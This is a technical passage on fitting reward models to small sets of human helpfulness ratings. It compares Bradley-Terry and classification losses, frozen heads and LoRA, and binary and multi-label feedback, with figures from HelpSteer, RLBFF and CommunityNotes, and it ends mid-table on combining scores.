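Pairing responses across prompts assumes that raters applied the same standard of helpfulness to every prompt. Suppose a rater accepts a vague explanation of quantum entanglement because they expect little from explanations of that topic, but rejects a much better explanation of floating ice because of one mistake. Pairing the two trains the reward model to score the vague explanation higher. The same problem arises if a strict rater judged one set of prompts and a lenient rater judged another.

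Binary cross-entropy on unpaired verdicts makes this assumption too, since it measures every text against the same cutoff. Same-prompt pairs cancel out differences between prompts, but 720 pairs is not many, and a prompt whose four texts all received the same verdict contributes none.

### Comparing Bradley-Terry with classification

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compared the Bradley-Terry loss with plain classification in more than 12,000 set-ups. Both methods started from the same pairwise comparisons. For classification, the researchers split each pair, labelled the winner 1 and the loser 0, and fitted a classifier to the individual texts. They used the classifier's score s as the reward.

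| What varied | Values |
|---|---|
| Generators | Three language models, each with and without extra fine-tuning |
| Tasks | Helpful replies, harmless replies |
| Texts in a pair | Random, similar in quality, far apart in quality |
| Wrong labels | Six levels, from about 5% to 38% |
| Comparisons | 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 |
| Reward model | Bradley-Terry network, classifier network, classifier made of decision trees |
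| Random seeds | Five |

All the reward models used representations from Gemma 2B. The researchers tested each one by having it choose the best of 500 texts for each test prompt, then scored the chosen texts with an existing reward model in place of human judges. Existing reward models had also supplied the training labels, to which the researchers deliberately added errors, concentrated on close pairs.

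Classification did better overall. Its performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose, though Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% were wrong. With 28–30% of labels wrong, classification did better at every size tested, from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

Human labels are probably noisy enough to favour classification. In the summary project described earlier, labellers agreed on 66.9% of comparisons of news summaries. If they made mistakes independently and equally often, each was wrong about 21% of the time. However, the smallest dataset in the experiment had 5,000 comparisons, and none of the labels came from people. Classification is therefore a reasonable default for a small, noisy dataset, but the results don't establish that it would perform better with 800 texts.

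It may seem strange that a classifier can do well after discarding the information about which text faced which. The explanation is that best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n texts, only uses the order of the scores. If r is the true quality and r̂ is the model's score, it is enough that for any two texts

(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0

so that the better text always scores higher. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choice as scores of 1, 10 and 1,000. The classifier in effect estimates how often a text would beat a randomly chosen opponent, and better texts win more often. Bradley-Terry also tries to get the probability right for every pair, which may be a harder task. Reinforcement learning, however, uses the size of the rewards as well as their order, so the spacing of the scores matters more there.

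Sun, Shen and Ton also had their simulated annotators compare texts written for different prompts. Reward models trained on these comparisons did better than models trained on same-prompt comparisons, especially when texts for the same prompt were close in quality. This is because texts for different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and larger differences are easier to judge. In one simple version of their theory, doubling the spread in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%.

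This is evidence for cross-prompt pairs, but from annotators that score every text on the same scale, whatever the prompt. People may find it much harder to say whether an explanation of ice is better than one of inflation.

### How much of the language model to train

A developer can train only the head, or train the language model too. Full training changes billions of weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes fewer computing resources because it keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, using thin matrices eight numbers wide reduces the trainable weights from 4.2 million to about 33,000.

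*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives two reasons for freezing the language model. The language model has already learned general representations from an enormous amount of text, while the head's weights depend entirely on the preference data. Earlier studies also found that refitting only the last layer on a smaller dataset could make a neural network more robust. The drawback is that the head can use only what the representation contains. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) makes this point about linear heads on models of images and text, and adds that the training comparisons determine what the head will reward.

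*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 500 to 10,000 preference pairs, again with simulated annotators. One approach fitted small models to frozen Gemma 2B representations, and the other trained Gemma 2B itself with LoRA. With few pairs or very noisy labels, the frozen approach did as well as LoRA or better, and its results varied less from run to run. It did about as well as LoRA throughout on the harmlessness task, but on the helpfulness task LoRA gained more from additional and cleaner labels and ended up performing better.

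The frozen approach was also much faster. With 10,000 pairs, a small neural network took 28 seconds to train on an ordinary processor, while LoRA took 79 minutes on a graphics card. With a frozen model, a developer computes each text's representation only once, so trying many settings takes little compute.

Xie and colleagues tested how few labels a linear head needs. They used a frozen model with 1.7 billion parameters and varied the number of training questions. Each question had two answers and an average of about 7.5 criteria, which gave about 15 yes-or-no labels per question.

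| Training questions | Approximate number of labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 750 | 0.767 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 0.805 |
| 250 | 3,800 | 0.818 |
| 500 | 7,500 | 0.828 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 0.834 |

The head reached most of its performance with 1,500 labels, and ten times as many raised its macro-F1 by only 0.029. The same language model had a macro-F1 of 0.443 when prompted to write a yes-or-no verdict instead. The head evidently used information in the representation that the model's written verdicts didn't reflect.

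These figures are encouraging for a small project, but the labels came from GPT-4o, a larger language model, and are probably more consistent than labels from several people would be. The head's macro-F1 also fell from 0.835 to 0.741 when the test set included answers from two unfamiliar model families.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the head simpler inputs. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a representation into separate, more interpretable features, and keeps the features that matter for preferences. On three preference tasks, it beat most of the mainstream reward models in the comparison while training less than 1% as many parameters.

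The reward model can also be a small encoder, a language model that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in missing words. Encoders can have far fewer parameters than chat models. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained encoders with 150 million and 400 million parameters on public preference data. For some runs she froze the lower layers and used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. She trained specialist models for three kinds of task and a single model for all three.

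| Accuracy on RewardBench (%) | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M specialists | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| 400M specialists | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| 400M single model | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The 400M reasoning specialist matched a model 175 times its size. Chat was the weakest of the three areas and is probably the closest to general helpfulness, but further training on conversations raised the large specialist's score to 83.9%.

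The comparison makes the small models look better than they are, as Pan acknowledges. Her encoders received both options together and filled in a blank to name the better one, whereas the official test scores each text separately. An ordinary classification head did worse in her early experiments. A model that needs two texts can't give one text a score, so finding the best of 16 candidates takes at least 15 comparisons. She also didn't test each technique separately.

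*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) fits a 150-million-parameter encoder to ratings from 1 to 5 and uses its output, a number between 0 and 1, as the reward for a single text. But the encoder needs to compare each text with a reference answer, which many helpfulness projects don't have.

No study seems to have directly compared a modern small encoder with a frozen larger model on a few hundred human ratings. The closest evidence is from *Reusing Embeddings*, where frozen Gemma 2B representations beat a fully trained GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, in every condition. For 800 texts, it makes sense to start with a linear head on a frozen model and switch to LoRA only if LoRA clearly does better on the development sets.

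### Regularisation and when to stop

Even a linear head can overfit badly. With 2,048 weights and only 800 texts, it can usually reproduce every training label, even if the labels are random. A low training loss is therefore almost no evidence that the model will predict ratings of new texts well.

One way to control this is an L2 penalty, which adds λ(w₁² + w₂² + …) to the loss. A weight then becomes large only if that improves the fit on many texts. The developer tries several values of λ, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and keeps the one that does best on the development sets.

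Another way to limit overfitting is to stop training early. During training, the loss on the development set usually falls, then rises as the model starts to memorise the training data. Sun, Shen and Ton trained their neural networks for up to 30 passes over the data but stopped after three passes without improvement. Xie and colleagues made 200 passes and kept the version of the head with the lowest development loss.

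The number of passes that counts as brief depends on how often each pass updates the weights. Xie and colleagues updated the weights once per pass, so their 200 passes made 200 updates. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* describes a LoRA reward model trained for two passes to reduce the risk of brittle reward patterns. With batches of 16 texts, two passes over 800 texts would make 100 updates.

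### Class weights and random seeds

Only 24 of the 800 training texts in the constructed dataset are biased. A head that always answers "not biased" is right 97% of the time and is useless. One remedy is to give each positive example more weight in the loss. To make the two classes count equally, the weight would be 776 / 24, or about 32:

−32 y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Xie and colleagues weight positive examples in this way. Balancing the training set is an alternative, but doing so by discarding texts would leave only 24 biased texts and 24 others.

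Weighting multiplies the predicted odds by 32, so a text with a 3% chance of being called biased comes out at about 50%. Subtracting log 32, or about 3.5, from the score roughly corrects this. Weighting also magnifies rating mistakes, since a text that a rater wrongly marked as biased counts as much as 32 texts not marked as biased, and it can't make 24 examples as varied as 240. The "helpful" label, with 480 positive and 320 negative examples, needs no weighting.

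Results also vary by chance with the head's starting weights, the order of the training texts and the choice of development prompts. A random seed fixes these choices, so repeating the fit with several seeds, perhaps five, shows how much the results vary. If the difference between two settings is smaller than the spread across seeds, there is no reason to prefer either. In a development set of 160 texts, a single text changes accuracy by 0.6 percentage points.

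A linear head with an L2 penalty has one best solution, so the starting weights don't matter if training converges. They matter more for LoRA and for neural-network heads. The developer can average the scores from the repeated fits. *Reusing Embeddings* tested averages of ten models, which generally did better than single models, though the benefit shrank when fewer than 5% of labels were wrong.

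### What a predicted probability of 0.7 means

When a reward model trained on yes-or-no verdicts gives a new text a probability of 0.7, raters should say "yes" to about 70% of the texts that receive that probability. The number doesn't measure how helpful the text is. If 50 test texts have predictions close to 0.7, the developer should expect about 35 "yes" verdicts. If there are only 25, the model is overconfident.

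The raters never recorded anything except 0 and 1, but the loss still favours predictions in between. Suppose that the model can't tell ten training texts apart, and that raters found seven of them helpful. The average loss for predicting p for all ten is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. Predicting 0.5 gives 0.69, and predicting 0.99 gives 1.39.

So binary feedback still produces a graded reward. Probabilities of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.92 rank three candidate texts, but rounding them to "yes" or "no" would give all three the same reward. Xie and colleagues used the unrounded probabilities as rewards and rounded only when measuring accuracy.

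The grade measures how likely a rater is to say "yes", which isn't quite the same as how good the text is. An adequate text that every rater would accept can score higher than a brilliant one that some would reject.

Probabilities can also bunch up near 0 or 1. Xie and colleagues used their heads as rewards for training a generator, which GPT-4o then graded from 0 to 1. The head on an 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the head on a 1.7-billion-parameter model (macro-F1 of 0.864 against 0.835), but the generator trained with it scored lower (0.506 against 0.643). The researchers suggest that the larger model's rewards were so close to 0 or 1 that they hardly distinguished one text from another. Using the score s instead of p spreads such values out, though best-of-n would choose the same text either way. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to scores of 4.6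 and 6.9.

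## What one yes-or-no label teaches and what several labels teach

A developer learns from a yes-or-no verdict that a rater rejected a text, but not why. In the constructed dataset, raters rejected 400 of the 1,000 explanations. Suppose they called a text helpful only if it was both accurate and clear, and that accuracy and clarity were independent. The 400 rejected texts would then include 200 that were accurate but unclear, 150 that were clear but inaccurate, and 50 that were neither.

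In a binary dataset, all 400 failed texts are recorded as 0. If the raters also answered the questions about accuracy and clarity, the three groups have different records. Those two labels carry 1.53 bits per text, of which the verdict accounts for 0.97. The other 0.56 bits describe why texts failed.

### How a rejection changes the weights

The missing reasons affect training directly. With binary cross-entropy, each text changes the head's weights by

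−η(p − y)h

where η is a small step size and p, y and h are the predicted probability, the rating and the representation, as before. In the earlier example, the model gave text A, the clear but wrong explanation of floating ice, a 0.70 probability of being helpful. The rater said "no", so the weights change by −0.70ηh. This lowers the score of everything the representation records about text A, including whatever marks it as clearly written.

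With separate heads, the same text changes each head's weights differently. The clarity head predicted 0.90 and the rater said "yes", so its weights change by +0.10ηh. The accuracy head predicted 0.60 and the rater said "no", so its weights change by −0.60ηh, a correction six times as large.

A binary head can recover from lowered clarity weights, because all 480 helpful texts in the training set are clear and push those weights back up. But this recovery uses up ratings, and a small project has few to spare. Accuracy labels identify all 160 inaccurate texts in the training set, whereas binary labels group them with 160 accurate texts that raters rejected for being unclear.

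### How length can stand in for quality

A reward model can learn a feature that is easy to detect in place of one that is hard to detect. Length is the usual example. Suppose that 80% of clear explanations are long, because they spell out each step, that only 20% of unclear ones are long, and that length is unrelated to accuracy.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and clear (helpful) | 480 | 120 |
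| Accurate but unclear | 40 | 160 |
| Clear but inaccurate | 120 | 30 |
| Neither | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 650 | 350 |

A model that calls every long text helpful and every short text unhelpful agrees with the raters on 710 of the 1,000 texts, compared with 600 for a model that calls everything helpful. A model trained only on the verdicts can therefore improve its agreement by learning to use length, even though no rater cared about it. But the length rule wrongly approves 170 long texts, and 120 of these are clear but inaccurate, like a longer version of text A.

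With separate labels, length no longer helps the accuracy head, because exactly 80% of both the long and the short texts are accurate. Length still helps the clarity head, since 92% of the long texts are clear and only 43% of the short ones are. In this example, then, separate labels limit the shortcut to one head but don't remove it. If long texts also tended to be more accurate, both heads could use length.

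More verdicts would also help. Once a model can detect accuracy and clarity, length adds no information about the verdict, so with enough texts the model should stop relying on it. The shortcut does the most harm when there are few ratings or when the representation contains little information about accuracy. Accuracy labels can't fix the second problem, but they do reveal it, because the accuracy head will do no better on the test set than always answering "yes".

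No published study seems to have fitted a binary, a multi-label and a combined reward model to the same few hundred human ratings and tested all three on the same texts. The closest in design is *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which compared six types of feedback and also fitted joint reward models. But its feedback was simulated, and its tasks included controlling simulated bodies but not writing. It concludes that joint models can perform well but need more work. Comparing the three models on ratings of text therefore means piecing together studies that each varied something else as well.

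### Three kinds of complaint about a chatbot

The study with real people that comes closest to the hidden-reasons example is *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers talked to chatbots that could search the internet. After each reply, they said whether it was satisfactory and, if it wasn't, wrote what was wrong. They also chose one of four options: the chatbot needed a better search query, it should have paid more attention to relevant search results, it had some other problem, or it had no problem.

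In the first round of training data, workers found fault with 18,655 of 38,523 replies. They blamed the search query for 5,179 of these, the use of the results for 6,875 and something else for 6,601. Yes-or-no labels would have merged these three problems, which are roughly equal in size and need different fixes.

The researchers trained two chatbots on different parts of this feedback, then had people talk to the new versions. BlenderBot 2 reads search results and replies in one step, while SeeKeR first writes out the relevant knowledge. Of the several methods the researchers tried for learning from the verdicts, Director worked best. It gives the generator a second head that scores each possible next token, so the generator can avoid tokens that lead to bad replies.

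| Feedback used in training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Binary verdicts, with Director | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Multiple-choice reasons, with corrections | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Reasons, corrections and binary verdicts | 47.0% | 59.1% |

For BlenderBot 2, verdicts alone brought a gain of 4.6 percentage points, reasons and corrections brought 8.8, and all of them together brought 13.8, close to the sum of the separate gains. For SeeKeR, the combined gain was 9.8 points, well below the sum of 13.6. Combined feedback did best for both chatbots, but how much the second kind added depended on the chatbot.

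The reasons also helped target the improvement at the faults people had identified. People blamed 12.1% of the original BlenderBot 2's replies on a poor search query. Training on verdicts hardly changed this (11.4%), but training on reasons and corrections reduced it to 8.4%.

Unfortunately, the workers supplied corrections along with their reasons. A worker who blamed the search query also wrote a better one, and a worker who blamed the use of the results marked the relevant passage. For other problems, the worker wrote a better reply. Training BlenderBot 2 on the better replies alone raised the share of good replies to 40.3%, so much of the 8.8-point gain may have come from the corrections. Workers could also choose only one reason per reply, so if a reply had two faults, only one was recorded. Xu and colleagues compared generators, so their results do not show how accurately a reward model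 would have predicted the workers' judgements.

### HelpSteer's argument about length

In *HelpSteer*, Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict a binary reward for overall helpfulness can learn spurious correlations, such as one between helpfulness and length. Ratings of several attributes should make this less likely, because they specify what was good about a response.

A 43-billion-parameter model wrote four responses to each of the dataset's 10,459 prompts. About 200 annotators in the United States then rated each response from 0 to 4, without comparing it with the others. Before starting, annotators took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses.

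| Attribute | Correlation with overall helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 |
| Coherence | 0.63 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 |
| Complexity | 0.24 |

Wang and colleagues report that the four attributes together account for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and take this as evidence that they cover it well. But correctness alone accounts for 72.7%, based on its squared correlation with helpfulness, so the other three attributes add only 0.3 percentage points, at least in a linear model. One reason may be that the guidelines define correctness broadly. A correct response contains no mistakes and covers everything the instruction asked for, which is close to a definition of helpfulness.

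A model could learn to reward length, but the same figures suggest it would gain little by doing so in this dataset, where verbosity alone accounts for only 6.5% of the variance in helpfulness. The claim may apply better to other preference datasets, and the paper cites earlier studies that found a link between length and preference.

For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with one head per attribute, then used its predictions to label a larger set of conversations. They used a method called SteerLM to train a 70-billion-parameter generator to write responses that matched given attribute scores. When generating responses, they requested a score of 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

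GPT-4 graded answers to the 80 two-turn questions in MT Bench on a scale from 1 to 10. The SteerLM generator scored 7.54, compared with 7.21 for one trained by reinforcement learning on a public dataset of preferences. Twelve volunteers ranked responses without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred the SteerLM generator to the reinforcement-learning one 62.9% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then left out one attribute at a time. The score fell to 6.92 without correctness, 7.07 without verbosity, 7.12 without complexity, 7.13 without coherence and 7.17 without overall helpfulness. Leaving out all five gave 6.90, which is hardly worse than leaving out correctness alone. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the score rose slightly, from 0.561 to 0.575, when they left out overall helpfulness. They suggest that optimising for helpfulness alone may make answers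 somewhat less correct. Since they ran each automatic test only once, small differences like this one are weak evidence.

None of this tests the claim about length. Testing it would require comparing a reward model fitted only to the overall helpfulness ratings with one fitted to all five attributes of the same responses. The reinforcement-learning generator used a different dataset, so its lower score may have nothing to do with the kind of feedback. It also wrote shorter responses than the SteerLM generator (832 characters on average, against 1,193), though the length argument might suggest they would be longer. However, the SteerLM generator was instructed to use maximum verbosity, and lowering that setting cut its average to 422 characters. The separate verbosity rating therefore gave developers useful control over length, but that is a different benefit from the one claimed.

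### Many principles or one

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later NVIDIA project with several of the same researchers, comes closer to a fair test. It starts from the observation that people approve of texts for different reasons. On some Reddit forums, the comment with the most votes is the funniest, while on Stack Exchange's mathematics site it tends to be the most correct. A model trained only on the votes has to learn from an unknown mixture of standards. *RLBFF* therefore gives the reward model a principle, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information", along with the prompt and response, and the model predicts whether the response satisfies that principle.

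They took the principles from comments that people had already written about responses. Their source was a public dataset with 40,821 prompts, two responses to each, and up to three written comments per response, each 50 to 250 words long. Turning these into yes-or-no labels took several steps:

1. A language model, DeepSeek V3, read each comment and listed the principles it mentioned. For each one, it quoted the supporting words and recorded whether the response satisfied the principle: yes, no or partly.
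2. The researchers discarded principles whose quotation didn't match the comment, which removed 2.2%.
3. They also discarded "helpfulness", which isn't a specific principle, and every principle marked "partly".
4. They kept a principle only if the other annotators' comments on the response contained one with a similar meaning, as measured by a model that compares short texts.

The last step reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Merging the ones that different annotators shared left 33,000, with 1,414 different wordings. Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted labels against the comments, and the majority agreed with the label 88.9% of the time.

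The reward model was a 70-billion-parameter language model trained to answer "Yes" or "No". Its reward for a response is the score s from the previous section, log p − log(1 − p), where p is the probability of "Yes".

For comparison, the researchers trained a Bradley-Terry model on preferences between the same responses. They also trained a yes-or-no model on the single principle "helpfulness", using responses that all three annotators rated on the same side of the line between "mostly helpful" and "slightly helpful".

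RM-Bench, one of their two main tests, is relevant to the length argument because it varies style separately from correctness. The more detailed and elaborately formatted answer is the better one in its easy comparisons and the worse one in its hard comparisons. JudgeBench, the other test, has difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, overall | JudgeBench |
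|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 89.2 | 64.2 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| One principle: "helpfulness" | 85.3 | 72.2 | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Many principles, tested with accuracy only | 85.3 | 79.6 | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Many principles | 85.5 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 76.3 |

When style favoured the wrong answer, the Bradley-Terry model lost 25 points, the single-label model lost 13, and the model trained on many principles lost 5. This is the best evidence here for HelpSteer's claim, since the single-label model depended more on style than the model trained on many principles. But the Bradley-Terry model, which learns from pairwise comparisons, did worst, so the problem isn't limited to yes-or-no labels.

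Two things besides the training labels may have helped the many-principles model. It needs a principle at test time, and the researchers chose one for each type of question, such as "accuracy of facts" for conversations. This gave it a hint about what the benchmark rewards, which the other two models didn't have. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions they used "ethical compliance", an odd choice for logic puzzles. If they chose it by trying several principles on the benchmark, the score is inflated. When they used accuracy for every question instead, the advantage on JudgeBench disappeared (70.9 against 71.4 for the single label), though most of the gain on hard RM-Bench comparisons remained. The comparison doesn't include a model trained only on accuracy labels, so we can't tell whether the RM-Bench gain came from having many principles or from asking about the right one.

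The advantage was also much smaller in a smaller model. At 8 billion parameters, the many-principles model scored 72.5 on RM-Bench and 64.0 on JudgeBench, compared with 71.4 and 62.9 for the Bradley-Terry model.

The amount of data mattered less than one might expect. When Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition of "similar meaning", they kept only 11,000 examples, and the 70-billion-parameter model still scored 81.9 and 73.7. A looser definition gave 95,000 examples, but the scores, 82.8 and 72.3, were both lower than with 33,000. Labels that annotators agreed on evidently helped more than a larger number of doubtful ones. But even the smallest version required comments from thousands of annotators, and the filter discarded most of those comments. The researchers did not test the method with comments on 800 texts.

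### Three scores that did no better than one

Several scores don't always help. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, varied the number of scores directly, although a language model supplied them instead of people. For summaries by 13 different systems, they collected three kinds of feedback from the same 70-billion-parameter model:

- one overall score from 1 to 5
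- three scores from 1 to 5, for faithfulness to the document, completeness and conciseness
- three percentages for the same qualities, based on checking each sentence of the summary and each key fact in the document

They used each kind to pair a better summary with a worse one of the same document, then trained an 8-billion-parameter generator on 92,000 of these pairs. The training method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the generator directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model. People then checked a sample of the new summaries sentence by sentence and fact by fact. The table shows averages over the three qualities, on a scale from 0 to 1.

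| Feedback | Automatic check | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.632 | 0.774 |
| One overall score | 0.662 | 0.820 |
| Three scores from 1 to 5 | 0.662 | 0.819 |
| Three detailed percentages | 0.735 | 0.879 |

Replacing one score with three made no difference, even though the three scores agreed better with human judgements of individual summaries (a correlation of 0.589, against 0.470). The likely reason is that the researchers averaged the three scores before choosing pairs, so the generator never received them separately. A summary with scores of 5, 3 and 4 counted the same as one with 4, 4 and 4, which is the ambiguity that separate scores are meant to remove.

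With the three coarse scores, 81% of the rejected summaries came from older systems that weren't large language models, compared with only 5% of the preferred ones. The pairs therefore mostly taught the generator to write like a modern language model, which it already did. Checking individual sentences and facts narrowed this gap, with older systems writing 31% of the rejected summaries and 19% of the preferred ones. In this experiment, the generator needed feedback based on a closer check of each summary, which the three coarse scores didn't provide.

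Careful examination by people is expensive. Song and colleagues cite a project that spent more than $30,000 on detailed human feedback for 2,025 summaries, or about $15 per summary. That feedback may be worth the money, though. When Song and colleagues trained the same generator on the roughly 1,000 pairs available from that project, its automatic score rose from 0.632 to 0.666, about as much as it did with 92,000 pairs based on coarse machine scores. The two sets of pairs came from different documents and summaries, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

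They also trained generators on one quality at a time. Training only for conciseness raised the conciseness score by 0.442 but lowered completeness by 0.090, while training only for completeness slightly lowered faithfulness and conciseness. A generator trained on a single overall score may also improve in one quality and get worse in another, and a developer with no separate scores wouldn't see this.

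### How well a model can learn the reasons

Collecting reasons is of little use if a reward model can't predict them. Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test with human labels in *CommunityNotes*, using a dataset they built from the fact-checking programme described earlier. It has 104,966 posts with the notes contributors wrote about them. Each note has a label, helpful or unhelpful, and reasons from a list of 18, eight for helpful notes and ten for unhelpful ones.

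They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The constructed test set of 200 contains six biased explanations. Suppose that a head flags eight texts as biased, and three of them are. Its precision is 3/8, its recall is 3/6 and its F1 is 0.43. The head that never flags anything has higher accuracy but an F1 of 0, so F1 is a better measure than accuracy for rare labels.

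On English notes, the best F1 was 0.920 for the verdict and 0.665 for the reasons. The two models that did best on the verdict had 7 and 8 billion parameters, but smaller encoders matched or beat them on the reasons, so using a larger model doesn't seem to help with the reasons.

The averages conceal large differences between reasons. These are results for the encoder that did best overall.

| Reason | Notes in the English test set | F1 |
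|---|---|---|
| Addresses the claim | 6,630 | 0.794 |
| Gives important context | 5,222 | 0.713 |
| Argumentative or biased | 1,454 | 0.658 |
| Incorrect | 780 | 0.345 |
| Hard to understand | 156 | 0.306 |
| Irrelevant sources | 84 | 0.096 |

For two rare reasons, "empathetic" and "informative", the F1 was 0.00. Rarity doesn't fully explain the low scores. If "incorrect" was as common in the training set as in the test set, the model had about 2,700 examples of it and still did poorly. The wording of a biased note often reveals the bias, but the model needs to know the facts to recognise an incorrect note. This is discouraging for the constructed example, where the developer needs the accuracy label most. Asking about a quality doesn't make it easy to predict, and a head called "accuracy" may be measuring something else, as the next section discusses.

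Some of the difficulty comes from how Community Notes records reasons. Its algorithm gives each note only the two reasons that fit best, so a note that is clear, addresses the claim and gives important context will have one of those three recorded as absent. The model often confused these three reasons. The reasons also depend on the verdict. An unhelpful note can't have "clear" as a reason, so this system couldn't record Text A as "clear, but not accurate". A team that writes its own form should let raters praise a text they reject.

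The F1 of 0.920 for the verdict also needs qualification. About two thirds of the notes were helpful, so if the F1 is for helpful notes, a model that always answered "helpful" would score about 0.8. More importantly, Xing and colleagues removed every note that was awaiting a decision. A note counts as helpful only if its score iₙ is above 0.40, and as unhelpful only if the score is below roughly zero, or lower still for notes with a strong viewpoint. The data therefore exclude the notes in between, including the borderline cases that would be hardest for a reward model to classify. A small project can't discard its borderline texts, because the generator will keep producing them.

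People also wrote these notes, so the model never judged generated text. Its English training set had about 41,000 posts. The smaller models learned the verdict and the reasons together, with no verdict-only version for comparison. The results therefore show that reasons are harder to predict than verdicts, but not whether learning the reasons helps a model predict the verdict.

One part of the study is more encouraging for small projects. Community Notes doesn't define its reasons properly, so Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o write a definition of each from 40 examples. A second program then tried variations and kept those that improved predictions. The researchers tested the definitions first on language models with no training on the notes, then on encoders trained on all the notes.

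| Model | Verdict F1, without → with definitions | Reason F1, without → with definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained on notes | 0.636 → 0.785 | 0.126 → 0.344 |
| Mistral 7B, untrained on notes | 0.761 → 0.786 | 0.135 → 0.324 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on notes | 0.890 → 0.899 | 0.663 → 0.672 |
| DeBERTa-large, trained on notes | 0.896 → 0.896 | 0.665 → 0.677 |

Definitions made a large difference to models without training examples but very little to models trained on tens of thousands. The trained encoders gained so little that the extra layer used to add the definitions might explain the improvement. A team with a few hundred ratings is between these two cases, so it may well benefit from giving the model the same definitions as the raters. Forty examples for each of 18 reasons would be at most 720 examples, which a small project could collect.

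### When one verdict is enough

Separate labels help most when texts fail for several reasons. If nearly all the rejected texts fail for the same reason, that reason can be inferred from the "no" alone. Suppose that 95% of the explanations had been clear and 63% accurate, again independently. About 600 would still be helpful, but about 92% of the rejected texts would now be inaccurate. A binary head would in effect learn accuracy, so a separate accuracy label would add little.

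A label also adds little if raters almost always give it the same answer as the verdict. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.943 between correctness and helpfulness, so one accounts for 89% of the variance in the other. Response length had a correlation of only 0.08 with helpfulness, so a model could gain little by using length as a shortcut. For data like these, one overall rating would probably work nearly as well as separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. Texts on which the two ratings differ could still be informative, but a set of 800 would contain few of them.

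With enough yes-or-no labels, a reward model can come close to one trained on pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a small experiment on a public dataset of helpful and less helpful replies. One reward model learned from yes-or-no labels on unpaired replies, and another learned from pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The pairwise model was better at choosing between two replies, but its lead became marginal beyond 100,000 samples, far more than a project with 800 texts would have. Sun, Shen and Ton instead found an advantage for classification, perhaps because their labels contained more errors.

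A shortcut also does less harm if the reward model only ranks texts like the ones people rated. If the developer trains the generator on the reward model's scores, however, the generator can make its texts longer without making them clearer.

These cases don't justify dropping the verdict and collecting only labels, because no list of qualities is complete. An explanation can be accurate, clear and unbiased but answer the wrong question. In HelpSteer, the four specific attributes left 27% of the variance in helpfulness unexplained. Some of that is noise, but removing the overall rating also lowered the generator's score from 7.54 to 7.17, which suggests that the rating contained information the other attributes didn't. The verdict also takes a rater only five seconds, on the timings assumed earlier.

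A team can decide whether to add labels to the verdict by having raters answer every question for just the first 100 texts, then sorting the rejected texts by the labels they received. With the proportions in the constructed example, about 40 texts would be rejected: 20 accurate but unclear, 15 clear but inaccurate, and 5 neither accurate nor clear. That split is a good reason to keep both labels. If 37 of the 40 were inaccurate, the team could drop the other questions and spend the time on more texts.

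## Combining several labels into one reward

A reward model with separate heads for "accurate", "clear" and "biased" returns three scores for each text, but best-of-n and reinforcement learning both need a single score. Scalarisation combines the scores into one, which requires deciding, for instance, how much lost accuracy a gain in clarity can make up for.

### How the choice of rule changes the ranking

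Suppose that the generator also answers "Why does ice float?" with this invented explanation, text C:

> Ice floats because hydrogen bonds hold its molecules in an open lattice that is less dense than the liquid phase.

Text C is correct but hard for a beginner to follow. Text A is easy to read but wrong, because it states that water shrinks as it freezes. In the earlier example, the heads gave text A probabilities of 0.60 for "accurate", 0.90 for "clear" and 0.05 for "biased". Suppose they give text C 0.80, 0.55 and 0.05 for the same labels. Bias is a fault, so the developer instead uses the probability of "not biased", which is 0.95 for both texts.

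| Rule | Text A | Text C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0.817 | 0.767 | A |
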